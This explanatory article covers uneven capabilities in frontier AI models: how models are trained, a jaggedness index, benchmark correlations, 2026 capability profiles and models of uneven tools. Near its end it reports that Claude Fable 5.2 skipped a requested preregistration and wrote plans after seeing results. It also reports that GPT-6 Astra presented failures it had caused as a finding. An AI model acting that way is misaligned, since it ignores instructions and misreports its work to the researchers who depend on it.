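# Uneven capabilities in frontier AI models, and how task framing determines which skills they use

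## What does it mean for a model's abilities to be uneven?

Jaggedness, or unevenness, means that an artificial intelligence (AI) system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs markedly from the pattern people show. The usual example contrasts mathematics with reading analogue clocks. In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for pre-university students in which about 8% of contestants receive gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The model worked in ordinary language and scored 35 of 42 points within the 4.5-hour limit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares that result with clock reading, which the best model of March 2026 got right about half the time and people about nine times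 in ten.

Models have since improved at mathematics. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported full marks on the 2026 olympiad, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. Models still have trouble reading clocks. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) used two newer models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to read computer-generated clock faces. At times away from the quarter hours, the models' readings matched the intended time in only about half the pictures, compared with more than three quarters for a specialist clock reader. Children normally learn to read clocks years before they can solve olympiad problems, but AI systems can now solve those problems while still misreading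 clocks.

### How a language model is made and used

Most of these systems are large language models. A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes pretraining, the first stage of training. The network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", it should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then computes how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. Developers repeat this over a very large collection of web pages, books and transcripts. The networks are also very large. GPT-3, an OpenAI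 model from 2020, had about 175 billion weights.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, which isn't the same as answering a question. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen material, such as conversations, instructions with good responses, and well-structured programs. They also pay people to pick the best of several responses to the same request, and use those preferences to train the model further.

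Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards adds another kind of signal, which comes from automatically checking the result, such as whether code passes a test or a number is correct. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the results, and training makes the kinds of step that led to correct results more likely. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, drew wide attention to the approach. Stanford HAI describes DeepSeek-R1's method as comparing groups of outputs against predefined rules, with no labelled data and no second model acting as critic. The approach suits mathematics and programming because a machine can easily check the answers.

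After training, a model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, but its context changes. The context is all the text and images the model receives before it produces its next word. The prompt is the part of the context that a user or developer writes. Framing is everything in the input that signals what kind of task this is, including wording, format, an assigned role, examples and stated circumstances. The software usually picks each word at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

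Each word the model writes becomes part of the context for the words after it. A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, can therefore improve the answer by keeping intermediate results available to later steps. This text may not include everything that influenced the result. Many chatbots offer a "thinking" mode that produces a longer chain of thought before the reply.

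An agent is a model that works through many steps, using tools and acting on the results. It might search a folder, run a program, read the error message and edit the code. The software around the model, often called the harness, runs the tools, returns their output to the context and determines when to stop. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. In its comparison of models on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults to repair, Stanford HAI included only results from the same agent workflow, so that differences in score would reflect the models. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) also distinguish the model from the whole system. They compare the bare model with an unaided human, and acknowledge that this is a simplification, since in practice both have calculators and search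 engines.

### Where the idea comes from

AI systems had uneven abilities before language models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that they could be superhuman at some tasks and struggle with seemingly basic ones. Morris and colleagues summarise his finding, now called Moravec's paradox, as high-level reasoning taking relatively little computation compared with low-level perception. The 2025 results of ClockBench, a clock-reading test, fit the paradox well. The models had trouble seeing the clock hands, but The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported that models which read the time correctly almost always got the follow-up arithmetic right too, including time-zone conversions.

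Moravec's account, which ties weakness to perception, doesn't explain other failures well. GPT-3 could do complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, which one would expect to be easy for a computer. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, drawing on an experiment with consultants, wrote that AI creates a "jagged technological frontier" in which it does some tasks easily while others, "though seemingly similar in difficulty level", are beyond it. Unlike Moravec, who said roughly which tasks would be hard, they claimed that how difficult a task seems is a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

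Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined "jagged intelligence" in a social media post on 25 July 2024. His example was a model that wrongly answered which number is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, pointed him to it, and Karpathy replied that he might have come across the phrase before. O'Toole (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, and concludes that the paper probably inspired Karpathy's term. That term describes the system's intelligence as jagged, rather than the frontier between tasks.

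### Uneven compared with whom?

Karpathy also wrote, in a passage that The Indian Express quotes, that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, and he qualified both claims with "by human standards". The qualification is essential because whoever writes a test decides how hard it is, so scoring 35 out of 42 on an olympiad and reading half of a set of clocks correctly are not results on a common scale. The two results look strange together only because we know that very few people could earn the 35 points, while nearly everyone can read the clocks. Morris and colleagues accordingly describe jaggedness as "inherently anthropocentric", meaning that a model looks jagged to the extent that its profile of abilities differs from ours.

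Individual people have uneven abilities, so Morris and colleagues use groups as the baseline, either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. They accept that even a group has peaks and valleys. A model counts as smooth if its peaks and valleys follow the human ones, meaning that it is better or worse than people by the same margin on every task. The same ability can be a peak or a valley depending on which group is chosen. For example, writing passable programs would be a peak for a model compared with the average adult, but a valley compared with professional programmers.

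A pocket calculator is extremely jagged by this definition, but it doesn't mislead anyone. Language models are more confusing because they are broad and fluent enough that people make the same inferences about them as they do about other people. Karpathy's post contrasts them with human brains, in which knowledge and problem-solving are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. Examinations rely on this correlation. A bar exam tests a small part of what a lawyer does, but the result is still informative about the rest, partly because no human candidate has memorised large portions of the internet. The Yale Review points out that this assumption may not hold for a language model.

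François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of reasoning, says that AI has "a lot of different skills" but no general intelligence. Uneven performance doesn't prove this, because abilities that draw on a common source can still differ greatly in strength.

### Three claims under one name

Someone who calls a model uneven may mean that its scores differ between kinds of task, that it succeeds on one input but fails on another that looks similar, or that it shows a skill under one input but not under another. People often use evidence for one of these claims to support the others, though each calls for a different test.

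Differences between kinds of task are differences in average performance. PlanBench tests whether a system can produce a complete plan for moving blocks, goods or vehicles. In the results that Stanford HAI reprints, which cover eight problem types with 45 tasks each, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205 tasks and LAMA, a conventional planning program, solved 204. Their results on individual problem types were quite different. GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner tasks and LAMA solved 15, while on Rovers GPT-5 solved 14 and LAMA solved 34.

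A model's performance can flip between two similar inputs. An example in The Yale Review comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, double Friday's number, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer remains 190. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on such variants than on the originals.

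A flip from success on one version of a question to failure on another can happen because the model lacks a skill. The model may have succeeded on the first version because it saw that question in training. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier ones. The altered version may also require an additional skill. School problems rarely contain a number that the solver should ignore, so the kiwi variant tests whether the model ignores irrelevant information as well as whether it can do the arithmetic.

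A stronger claim is that a model shows a skill under one input and not under another. To support it, the task and the skill it needs must stay the same while the framing changes, and the model must succeed too consistently for luck to explain it. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) comes close to meeting these conditions. When asked which way the symbols on an eye chart pointed, Anthropic's model Claude, accessed through its API, was right on 98.6% of symbols with a full prompt and 50.1% with a reduced one. The score with the full prompt shows that Claude could see the symbols, so an inability to see them does not explain the lower score.

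The same remedy may not work for all models. In the same experiment, switching the chat products from fast to thinking mode raised Grok from 64.1% to 96.6% and Claude only from 76.3% to 78.9%, and it lowered GPT from 97.0% to 93.3%.

PlanBench has a less clean version of this test. Scrambling the task descriptions to disguise their structure leaves the underlying problems unchanged, but GPT-5's total falls from 205 to 152, while LAMA's stays at 204. People would probably also do worse if nonsense replaced the familiar words in a puzzle, so the drop alone doesn't show a failing specific to machines.

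Uneven abilities and sensitivity to wording can also occur separately. A calculator can't write an essay however the request is worded, so its abilities are uneven but don't depend on wording. A model that lagged people by the same margin in every subject would count as smooth under Morris and colleagues' definition, even if its failures within each subject depended on arbitrary differences in phrasing, which would make it hard to rely on.

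### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, which is what the speaker produces on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who gets lost in a long sentence still knows the grammar. In a model, competence is a skill that the trained weights can support under some input, and performance is the output on a particular run.

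A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability, because it fails to use one it has, or through some combination of the two, and a single score doesn't distinguish these causes. *Chronological Blindness* (2026), a study of how models judge time from images, sorts failures by cause. Some models could not put their answers in the required format, and those failures are weak evidence of what the models can perceive. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, produced valid output on every item of one task and still scored zero. It had learned the format without connecting what it saw to the six time categories, and a prompt that pointed out temporal cues helped somewhat. Even with the better prompts, the best open model scored about 0.40, compared with 0.89 for people. The study attributes much of the remaining gap to real limits in what the models represent, though further training narrowed it.

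Good performance needs the same scrutiny. The Yale Review describes a 2018 network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. It was more likely to answer "malignant" when the picture contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in photographs of malignant lesions. The network performed well but lacked part of the competence it appeared to have. Psychologists who study infants and animals design control experiments to catch this kind of problem, but AI researchers do not yet generally do so.

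A related distinction is between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. It gives an estimate of the model's upper limit, which matters to anyone asking whether the model could help with something dangerous. People who depend on the model for daily work need to know its tendencies, meaning how often a behaviour appears with the inputs people actually supply. The 98.6% on the eye charts is evidence of what Claude can do, but the result a user gets depends on the prompt they write. Morris and colleagues expect such gaps between a model's benchmark profile and what users experience. They suggest that users may not know how to prompt, or that the benchmark may not resemble real tasks.

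An unused skill is one that a model shows on some inputs but does not apply on others where it is needed. Identifying one requires both a success and a failure, but everyday reports usually contain only the failure. The Indian Express reports that when Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, they recommended walking. That answer alone does not show whether the models did not know that the car had to come along, or knew but did not use that knowledge.

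## How is unevenness measured, and how uneven are current models?

Differences between kinds of task are the easiest part of unevenness to measure, because they appear in average scores and can be measured without knowing why a model failed. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method that requires a list of abilities, a human score for each, and a scale that makes a mathematics test comparable with a picture puzzle. The choices made in each of these can change how uneven a model looks.

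### Choosing the abilities

A capability profile is a model's scores across a set of abilities or tasks, compared side by side. The set could consist of cognitive abilities such as reasoning, memory and world knowledge, an option Morris and colleagues describe. Psychologists have already classified these abilities in people. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of how human mental abilities group together, has about ten to twenty broad categories, few enough to fit on a chart but enough to show large weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues also took a cognitive approach in their proposed 2025 definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). But a list made for people may leave out skills that only machines have, and a model that passes a memory test may still do badly at work that requires memory.

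Practical skills, such as writing and coding, are easier for a user to interpret, and many benchmarks already test them. But it is hard to choose which skills to include. The US government's O*NET database lists 232 work activities, and the European Commission's ESCO classification has about 14,000 skills. Any short list is open to challenge, and the right list will change as AI changes people's jobs.

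Policymakers may care more about deployed impacts, meaning the tasks people give models and what those tasks are worth. A profile of deployed impacts always lags because it can only include existing uses.

Researchers can also derive the categories from the models' results. *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks* starts with 577 models and 50 benchmarks and treats two benchmarks as similar if the same models do well on both. This doesn't assume that a machine's abilities divide up the way a person's do, though it can't reveal an ability that no benchmark tests.

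### The jaggedness index

The next step puts every score on a human scale. For task i, let xᵢ be the model's score, μᵢ the average human score, and σᵢ the standard deviation of the human scores, which is a measure of how widely people differ. Subtracting μᵢ from xᵢ and dividing by σᵢ gives the z-score, the model's distance from the average person in standard deviations. Models sometimes beat people by enormous margins, and a single such result could swamp the rest of the profile. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the z-score at a limit C:

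z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

They use C = 3 as an example. If human scores follow a normal distribution, a z-score of 3.1 marks the 99.9th percentile, so this limit is near the top of the human range.

The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores. With N tasks and an average clipped score of z̄′, the formula is:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σᵢ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

J is 0 when the model is the same distance above or below people on every task. It reaches its maximum, C, when half the scores are at the upper limit and half at the lower one.

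Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question American mathematics contest for school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples.

| Model | AIME 2025 (human mean 6.24, SD 3.5) | z | ARC-AGI-1 (human mean 64.2%, SD 22.8) | z | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
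| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, and the puzzle z-score is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02. Their mean is about 0.49, and each lies about 1.50 from it, so J is 1.50. With only two tasks, J is always half the gap between the z-scores. Gemini 3 Pro has a smaller gap, so its J is 0.60 lower. Morris and colleagues interpret this drop as Gemini becoming smoother while its average ability rose.

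### How much does a fall in J mean?

Two tasks are too few to establish how jagged Gemini is. Morris and colleagues say their example only illustrates the formula, and they leave estimates for particular models to later research. The result also depends on how many tests represent each ability. Adding two more mathematics tests with the same z-score of 1.99 to Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile would lower J from 1.50 to 1.30 without any change in the model.

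The two human baselines come from different groups. AIME invites only people who did well in an earlier contest, so Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics average as an expert one, but they don't describe the ARC-AGI-1 average that way. If the mathematics baseline were a random sample of adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score would probably reach the limit of 3, which would raise J to 2.01.

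Because scores are clipped at 3, a model 4 standard deviations above people at one task and 40 above them at another would get 3 for both, and J would be 0. As models pass the human range on more tasks, J will fall towards zero even if the gaps between their abilities aren't closing. A higher limit would delay this but also give extreme scores more influence.

The highest possible z-score is 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. A model that made no mistakes on either test would therefore have a J of 0.47, which reflects only how well people do on the two tests.

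These ceilings affect the comparison between the two Geminis. From the older model to the newer one, the points lost on AIME fell from 1.80 to 0.75, and the share of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles missed fell from 59% to 25%. Both are cuts of 58%, so by that measure the newer model improved equally on both tests. J fell because the same proportional cut in errors equals 0.30 standard deviations on AIME and 1.49 on ARC-AGI-1.

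Neither way of counting is the correct one. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability is correct, since a small step in a benchmark score may be a large step in ability, or the reverse. It gives the example of IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. A z-score has the same weakness, because its unit is the spread among people. On a task that nearly everyone does well, people's scores barely differ, so a model that falls slightly short can get a very low z-score. The best-known examples of jaggedness come from simple everyday tasks, which are often of this kind.

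Morris and colleagues hope the index will help with forecasting as well as comparing models. They suggest that a very jagged AI would leave people with valuable work where it is weak. A smoother one might have little effect on jobs until it became cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly. Economists would need each model's whole profile to test this, because two models with the same J can be weak at entirely different things.

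### If models are uneven, why do their scores rise together?

Benchmark scores are highly correlated across AI models, although Karpathy contrasted AI with people, whose abilities he called highly correlated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks. Its *benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

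More than a century ago, psychologists found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They call the common element the general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a similar dimension dominates the benchmark scores of AI models. Epoch calls the main remaining pattern "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. It uses the common dimension to combine 39 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has no maximum, and its scale is arbitrary: Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

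Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks with few results spread over a long period will appear more correlated. This helps explain high correlations even between tests on which current models differ, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Comparing only models released in the same few months would better test whether today's models rank in the same order across benchmarks.

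Even a perfect correlation would be compatible with jaggedness. A rank correlation uses only the order in which models finish. If every model is good at mathematics and bad at reading clocks, the best mathematician among them may still be the best clock reader. Three invented models show how this works:

| Invented model | Mathematics z | Clock-reading z | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 0 | −2.0 | 1.00 |
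| Middle | 1 | −1.5 | 1.25 |
| Newest | 2 | −1.0 | 1.50 |

The two columns of scores have a correlation of exactly 1, so a single general factor accounts for all the differences between these models. Relative to people, though, all three models are worse at reading clocks than at mathematics, and J rises with each generation because mathematics improves faster than clock reading. The correlation can't show this because it compares the models only with one another, not with people.

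The correlations are evidence against the idea that each model has a random collection of strengths and weaknesses. If that were true, success in coding would barely predict success in mathematics, and the median correlation between categories would be far below 0.68. Models probably share most of the strengths and weaknesses that make them look strange. The general factor is also evidence against Chollet's view of AI, but it doesn't refute it, since scores would also rise together if developers trained each new model on more data of every kind.

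Models can still differ in their strengths. Squaring the median correlation of 0.73 gives 0.53, so for a typical pair of benchmarks, models' ranking on one accounts for about half the variation in their ranking on the other. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a score of 166 on Epoch's overall index, ahead of 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. These gaps are small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and overall scores can change by a couple of points between editions. For example, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 in October.

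### The profile in 2026

Stanford HAI uses a simpler scale than Morris and colleagues, dividing the best model's score each year by the human score on the same test. By 2025 the best models had reached or nearly reached the human level on doctoral-level science questions, questions that combine text with images, and AIME mathematics. Their score for fixing software bugs rose from about 60% of the human level to nearly 100% in a year. Agents that operate a computer through its ordinary programs improved from about 12% to 66.3% on the OSWorld test, within six percentage points of the human score.

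Models were much further behind humans at reading clocks. On ClockBench, the best model scored 50.1%, which is 56% of the human score of 90.1%. Robots did worse still, completing 12% of real household tasks. They succeeded 89.4% of the time in software simulations of robotic handling, so success in a simulator is poor evidence of what a robot can do in a real home. Robots seem to fit Moravec's paradox too, although their results depend on their bodies and controls as well as their models.

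The tests themselves add some unevenness, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly may lose the mark and look weaker than it is. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, at rates from 2% on a mathematics portion of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Those rates appear to describe the 50 questions that the reviewers' method flagged as most suspicious, so the rate for a whole test may be lower.

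Models do worse on real paid work than on most benchmarks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own organisation and marked the results as they would an employee's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and the researchers would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement or noticing patterns in examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch's house style, while a human designer made a clean and simple one.

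Newer models have not closed this gap. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's overall index. A model can therefore lead on the general factor and still fall short of an ordinary professional. But Epoch is one small research organisation, and the October round had only 11 tasks, so the results are a weak guide to office work in general.

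In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a broader test of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was "bad at software engineering". Its predecessor had also trailed in that field in Lee's breakdown, which suggests that the weakness wasn't an accident of one test. The test's designers chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate. The results are therefore useful for comparing models, but they don't show how AI compares with people across the economy.

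### Which famous weaknesses have closed?

Several of the best-known examples of unevenness are out of date. GPT-3 was unreliable at simple arithmetic, but its successors now outscore most entrants in mathematics contests. ARC-AGI-1 was a standard example of puzzles that people found easier than models did. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well below the human average of 64.2% on it, but Gemini 3 Pro scored above that average. Chatbots also miscounted the Rs in "strawberry" for a long time. An interviewer for Sana Labs told Mollick that OpenAI had announced a fix only a couple of weeks earlier, by which time models had won olympiad gold. The fix is weak evidence that models can now count letters in general, since a developer could train a model on that one word alone.

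Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, is better evidence because players must make many decisions in changing situations. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models struggled to win it at first but six months later won more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Epoch also removed the task of making a basic chart from its workplace test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Hong and colleagues say Epoch has now partly automated its chart-making.

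The newer models that Güzelant and colleagues used still had trouble reading clocks, although on different pictures from those in ClockBench. The newest evidence on robots is a claim by Anthropic about its own model, quoted by thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 beat other leading models, and most systems built specifically for robots, at controlling a simulated two-armed robot. That would be a large advance for a general-purpose model, but it's a simulator result, and household tasks are where robots have done badly.

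Models are probably becoming more even on many existing tests, but this list can't establish whether they are becoming more even overall, because the tests change as the models do. Stanford HAI notes that models now take only months to master tests that were meant to stay hard for years. Researchers then write new tests around whatever models still do badly. Old weaknesses drop out of the results once every model passes the tests for them, and new ones appear when someone thinks to test for them. To measure the trend properly, researchers would have to fix a broad set of tasks in advance and give it to each generation of models, with the same human baseline throughout.

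### Are the remaining gaps still simple errors?

Mollick uses "Jagged AGI" to mean a system that is nearly as capable as a human expert but has important gaps. In April 2025 he applied the term to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said these models were superhuman in some areas but so unreliable in others that it often took human expertise to know where they worked.

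He used the phrase again in November 2026, about Claude Fable 5.2, but described the gaps differently. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on One Useful Thing, he writes that "the jaggedness is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He uses AGI to mean an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. That excludes physical work and much of what people do with one another.

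Mollick's main example is a website about a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable 5.2 researched, wrote and built the site, and Mollick found no major errors when he checked it himself and with other AI systems. The first version was accurate but dull. When he asked for something beautiful, the model produced a childish game about ringing bells. It also gave confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes after he pointed it out, but it hadn't identified any of them itself. Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model, his own instructions or a difference in taste.

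There is good evidence that models' mistakes have changed since 2025. A system that builds such a site from a few requests makes different mistakes from one that can't count letters. The claim that simple errors no longer matter is harder to accept, even on Mollick's own evidence. He also asked Fable 5.2 to produce original economic research and to preregister the study, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and methods before doing the analysis. It never preregistered the study, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results. This was a failure to follow a plain instruction, not a matter of taste. GPT-6 Pro, acting as a reviewer, twice found problems that needed fixing. No human has fully checked the 182-page paper, so nobody knows how many simple errors remain.

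GPT-6 Astra made an equally basic mistake in Epoch's workplace test. Hong and colleagues describe an experiment in which it set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A competent researcher might well set the limit too low, but would be expected to investigate the missing answers before reporting them as a finding.

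Some users complain that models don't always understand what they want. The AI commentator thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He says that most of the feedback he has seen is negative. This is one commentator's reading of other people's impressions, not a quantitative measure such as a z-score. However, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its new models "nice to work with".

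Weaknesses in judgement are harder to measure than weaknesses in clock reading, which has a correct answer, because two good editors may disagree about whether a website is dull. Epoch's approach of marking a model's work against an employee's requirements is one way to address this, though it takes far more labour than an automatic test. If models' remaining weaknesses are increasingly ones of judgement, the benchmarks that are easiest to run will miss more of them.

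Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, quotes Mollick as wondering, "a bit anxiously", how long this phase of uneven capabilities will last. Morris and colleagues expect AI to remain jagged but accept that a sufficiently advanced system might learn any skills it lacked.

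## Can users tell in advance where a model will fail?

A known weakness does little harm because people can use another tool instead. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?*, a column reprinted from the Financial Times, points out that people use can openers on soup cans and hammers on nails. The economist Joshua Gans says in the column that with AI, "we don't know which is which". Not knowing matters most when the work is hard to check and mistakes have serious consequences. A user can easily fix clumsy prose but may not notice a security hole in a program that runs, or an invented fact in a well-written report.

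### Consultants with and without GPT-4

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The 758 participants, about 7% of the firm's non-managerial consultants, each did a practice task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts. GPT-4 was the most capable model available at the time.

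About half the consultants did 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 could do this kind of work from simple prompts, so the tasks counted as "inside the frontier".

The other consultants advised a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The researchers designed this task to be outside the frontier. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to get it wrong when given the instructions and all the material.

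| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand task: coherence out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI were also about 25% faster, and those who had done worst on the practice task gained most. On the brand task, AI reduced the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points on average.

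AI also made wrong answers more convincing. Graders who had not been told the right answer scored each brand recommendation for clarity and persuasiveness. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with AI scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without.

Training in prompting did not protect the consultants. The trained group did worse than the group given only GPT-4, although the evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.08). This suggests that learning how to use a model is different from learning when to use it.

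The researchers chose the brand task because GPT-4 struggled with it, so the experiment shows that AI can make experts worse at familiar work but doesn't measure how often this happens. The researchers also had to try several versions of the tasks before they were satisfied that each was on the intended side of the frontier, whereas the consultants had no chance to test the tasks beforehand. GPT-4 is more than three years old, and a current model might well solve the brand case, so the experiment is better evidence of how people rely on an uneven tool than of where today's models fail.

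### Gans's model of an uneven tool

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats the problem as one of missing information. Gans places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together, and the correct answer to each task is a number. The answers follow a Brownian motion, a random path on which the variance of the difference between two answers equals the distance between their tasks. Knowing one answer therefore helps predict the answers to nearby tasks but is little help with distant ones.

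The AI knows the correct answers at points scattered randomly along the line, with an average density of λ. For a task x between two known points a and b, it takes its answer from the straight line that joins the two known answers. The expected squared error is:

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the length of the gap. The AI therefore performs well across short gaps and is least reliable in the middle of long ones.

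The value of using the AI on a task is U = 1 − σ²(x)/q, and the value of doing without it is 0. The user's tolerance for error, q, is high when work is casual or easy to check and low when mistakes have serious consequences. Users know how reliable the AI is on average but don't know which gap their task falls into.

Averages can mislead such a user. Gans compares the AI to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If spans over 6 metres are unsafe, the simple average makes the bridge look safer than it is.

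With randomly scattered points, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ because long gaps contain more tasks. The average error within a gap is one sixth of its length, so the user should expect an error of 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average gap. For a user who can't see the gaps, using the AI for everything is worthwhile only if q is at least 1/(3λ). Gans expresses this condition as a reliability ratio, R = 3λq, which must be at least 1. The average value per task is then 1 − 1/R.

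A user who can see the error on each task in advance would use the AI only where σ²(x) is no greater than q. This always has some value, even when R is far below 1. Gans's formulas give these values:

| R | Value without seeing the errors | Value when seeing them | Gain from seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 (the user declines the AI) | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0 (the user breaks even) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
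| 3 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

Knowing where the errors are is most useful when R is 1, the point at which the AI is just good enough to use for everything. Below that point, people who can't tell where its errors are gain nothing from a slightly better AI, because they still won't use it. Well above it, the AI is so reliable for the user's purposes that a warning rarely changes what they do. R depends on the stakes as well as on the AI, so the same system could have an R of 3 for someone drafting a memo and 0.75 for someone checking a drug dose.

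Gans also argues that larger, better-trained models will remain jagged. Doubling λ halves the average gap, but the gaps vary just as much relative to that average, and users still land in gaps twice as long as the average. In absolute terms, though, every gap shrinks or stays the same, so a user with a fixed tolerance encounters fewer unacceptable errors. The jaggedness index, an absolute measure, could therefore fall while Gans's relative measure stayed constant.

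The claim also depends on new knowledge arriving at random. If developers found and filled the longest gaps first, coverage would become more even. Perfectly even spacing would halve the expected error for the same number of known points.

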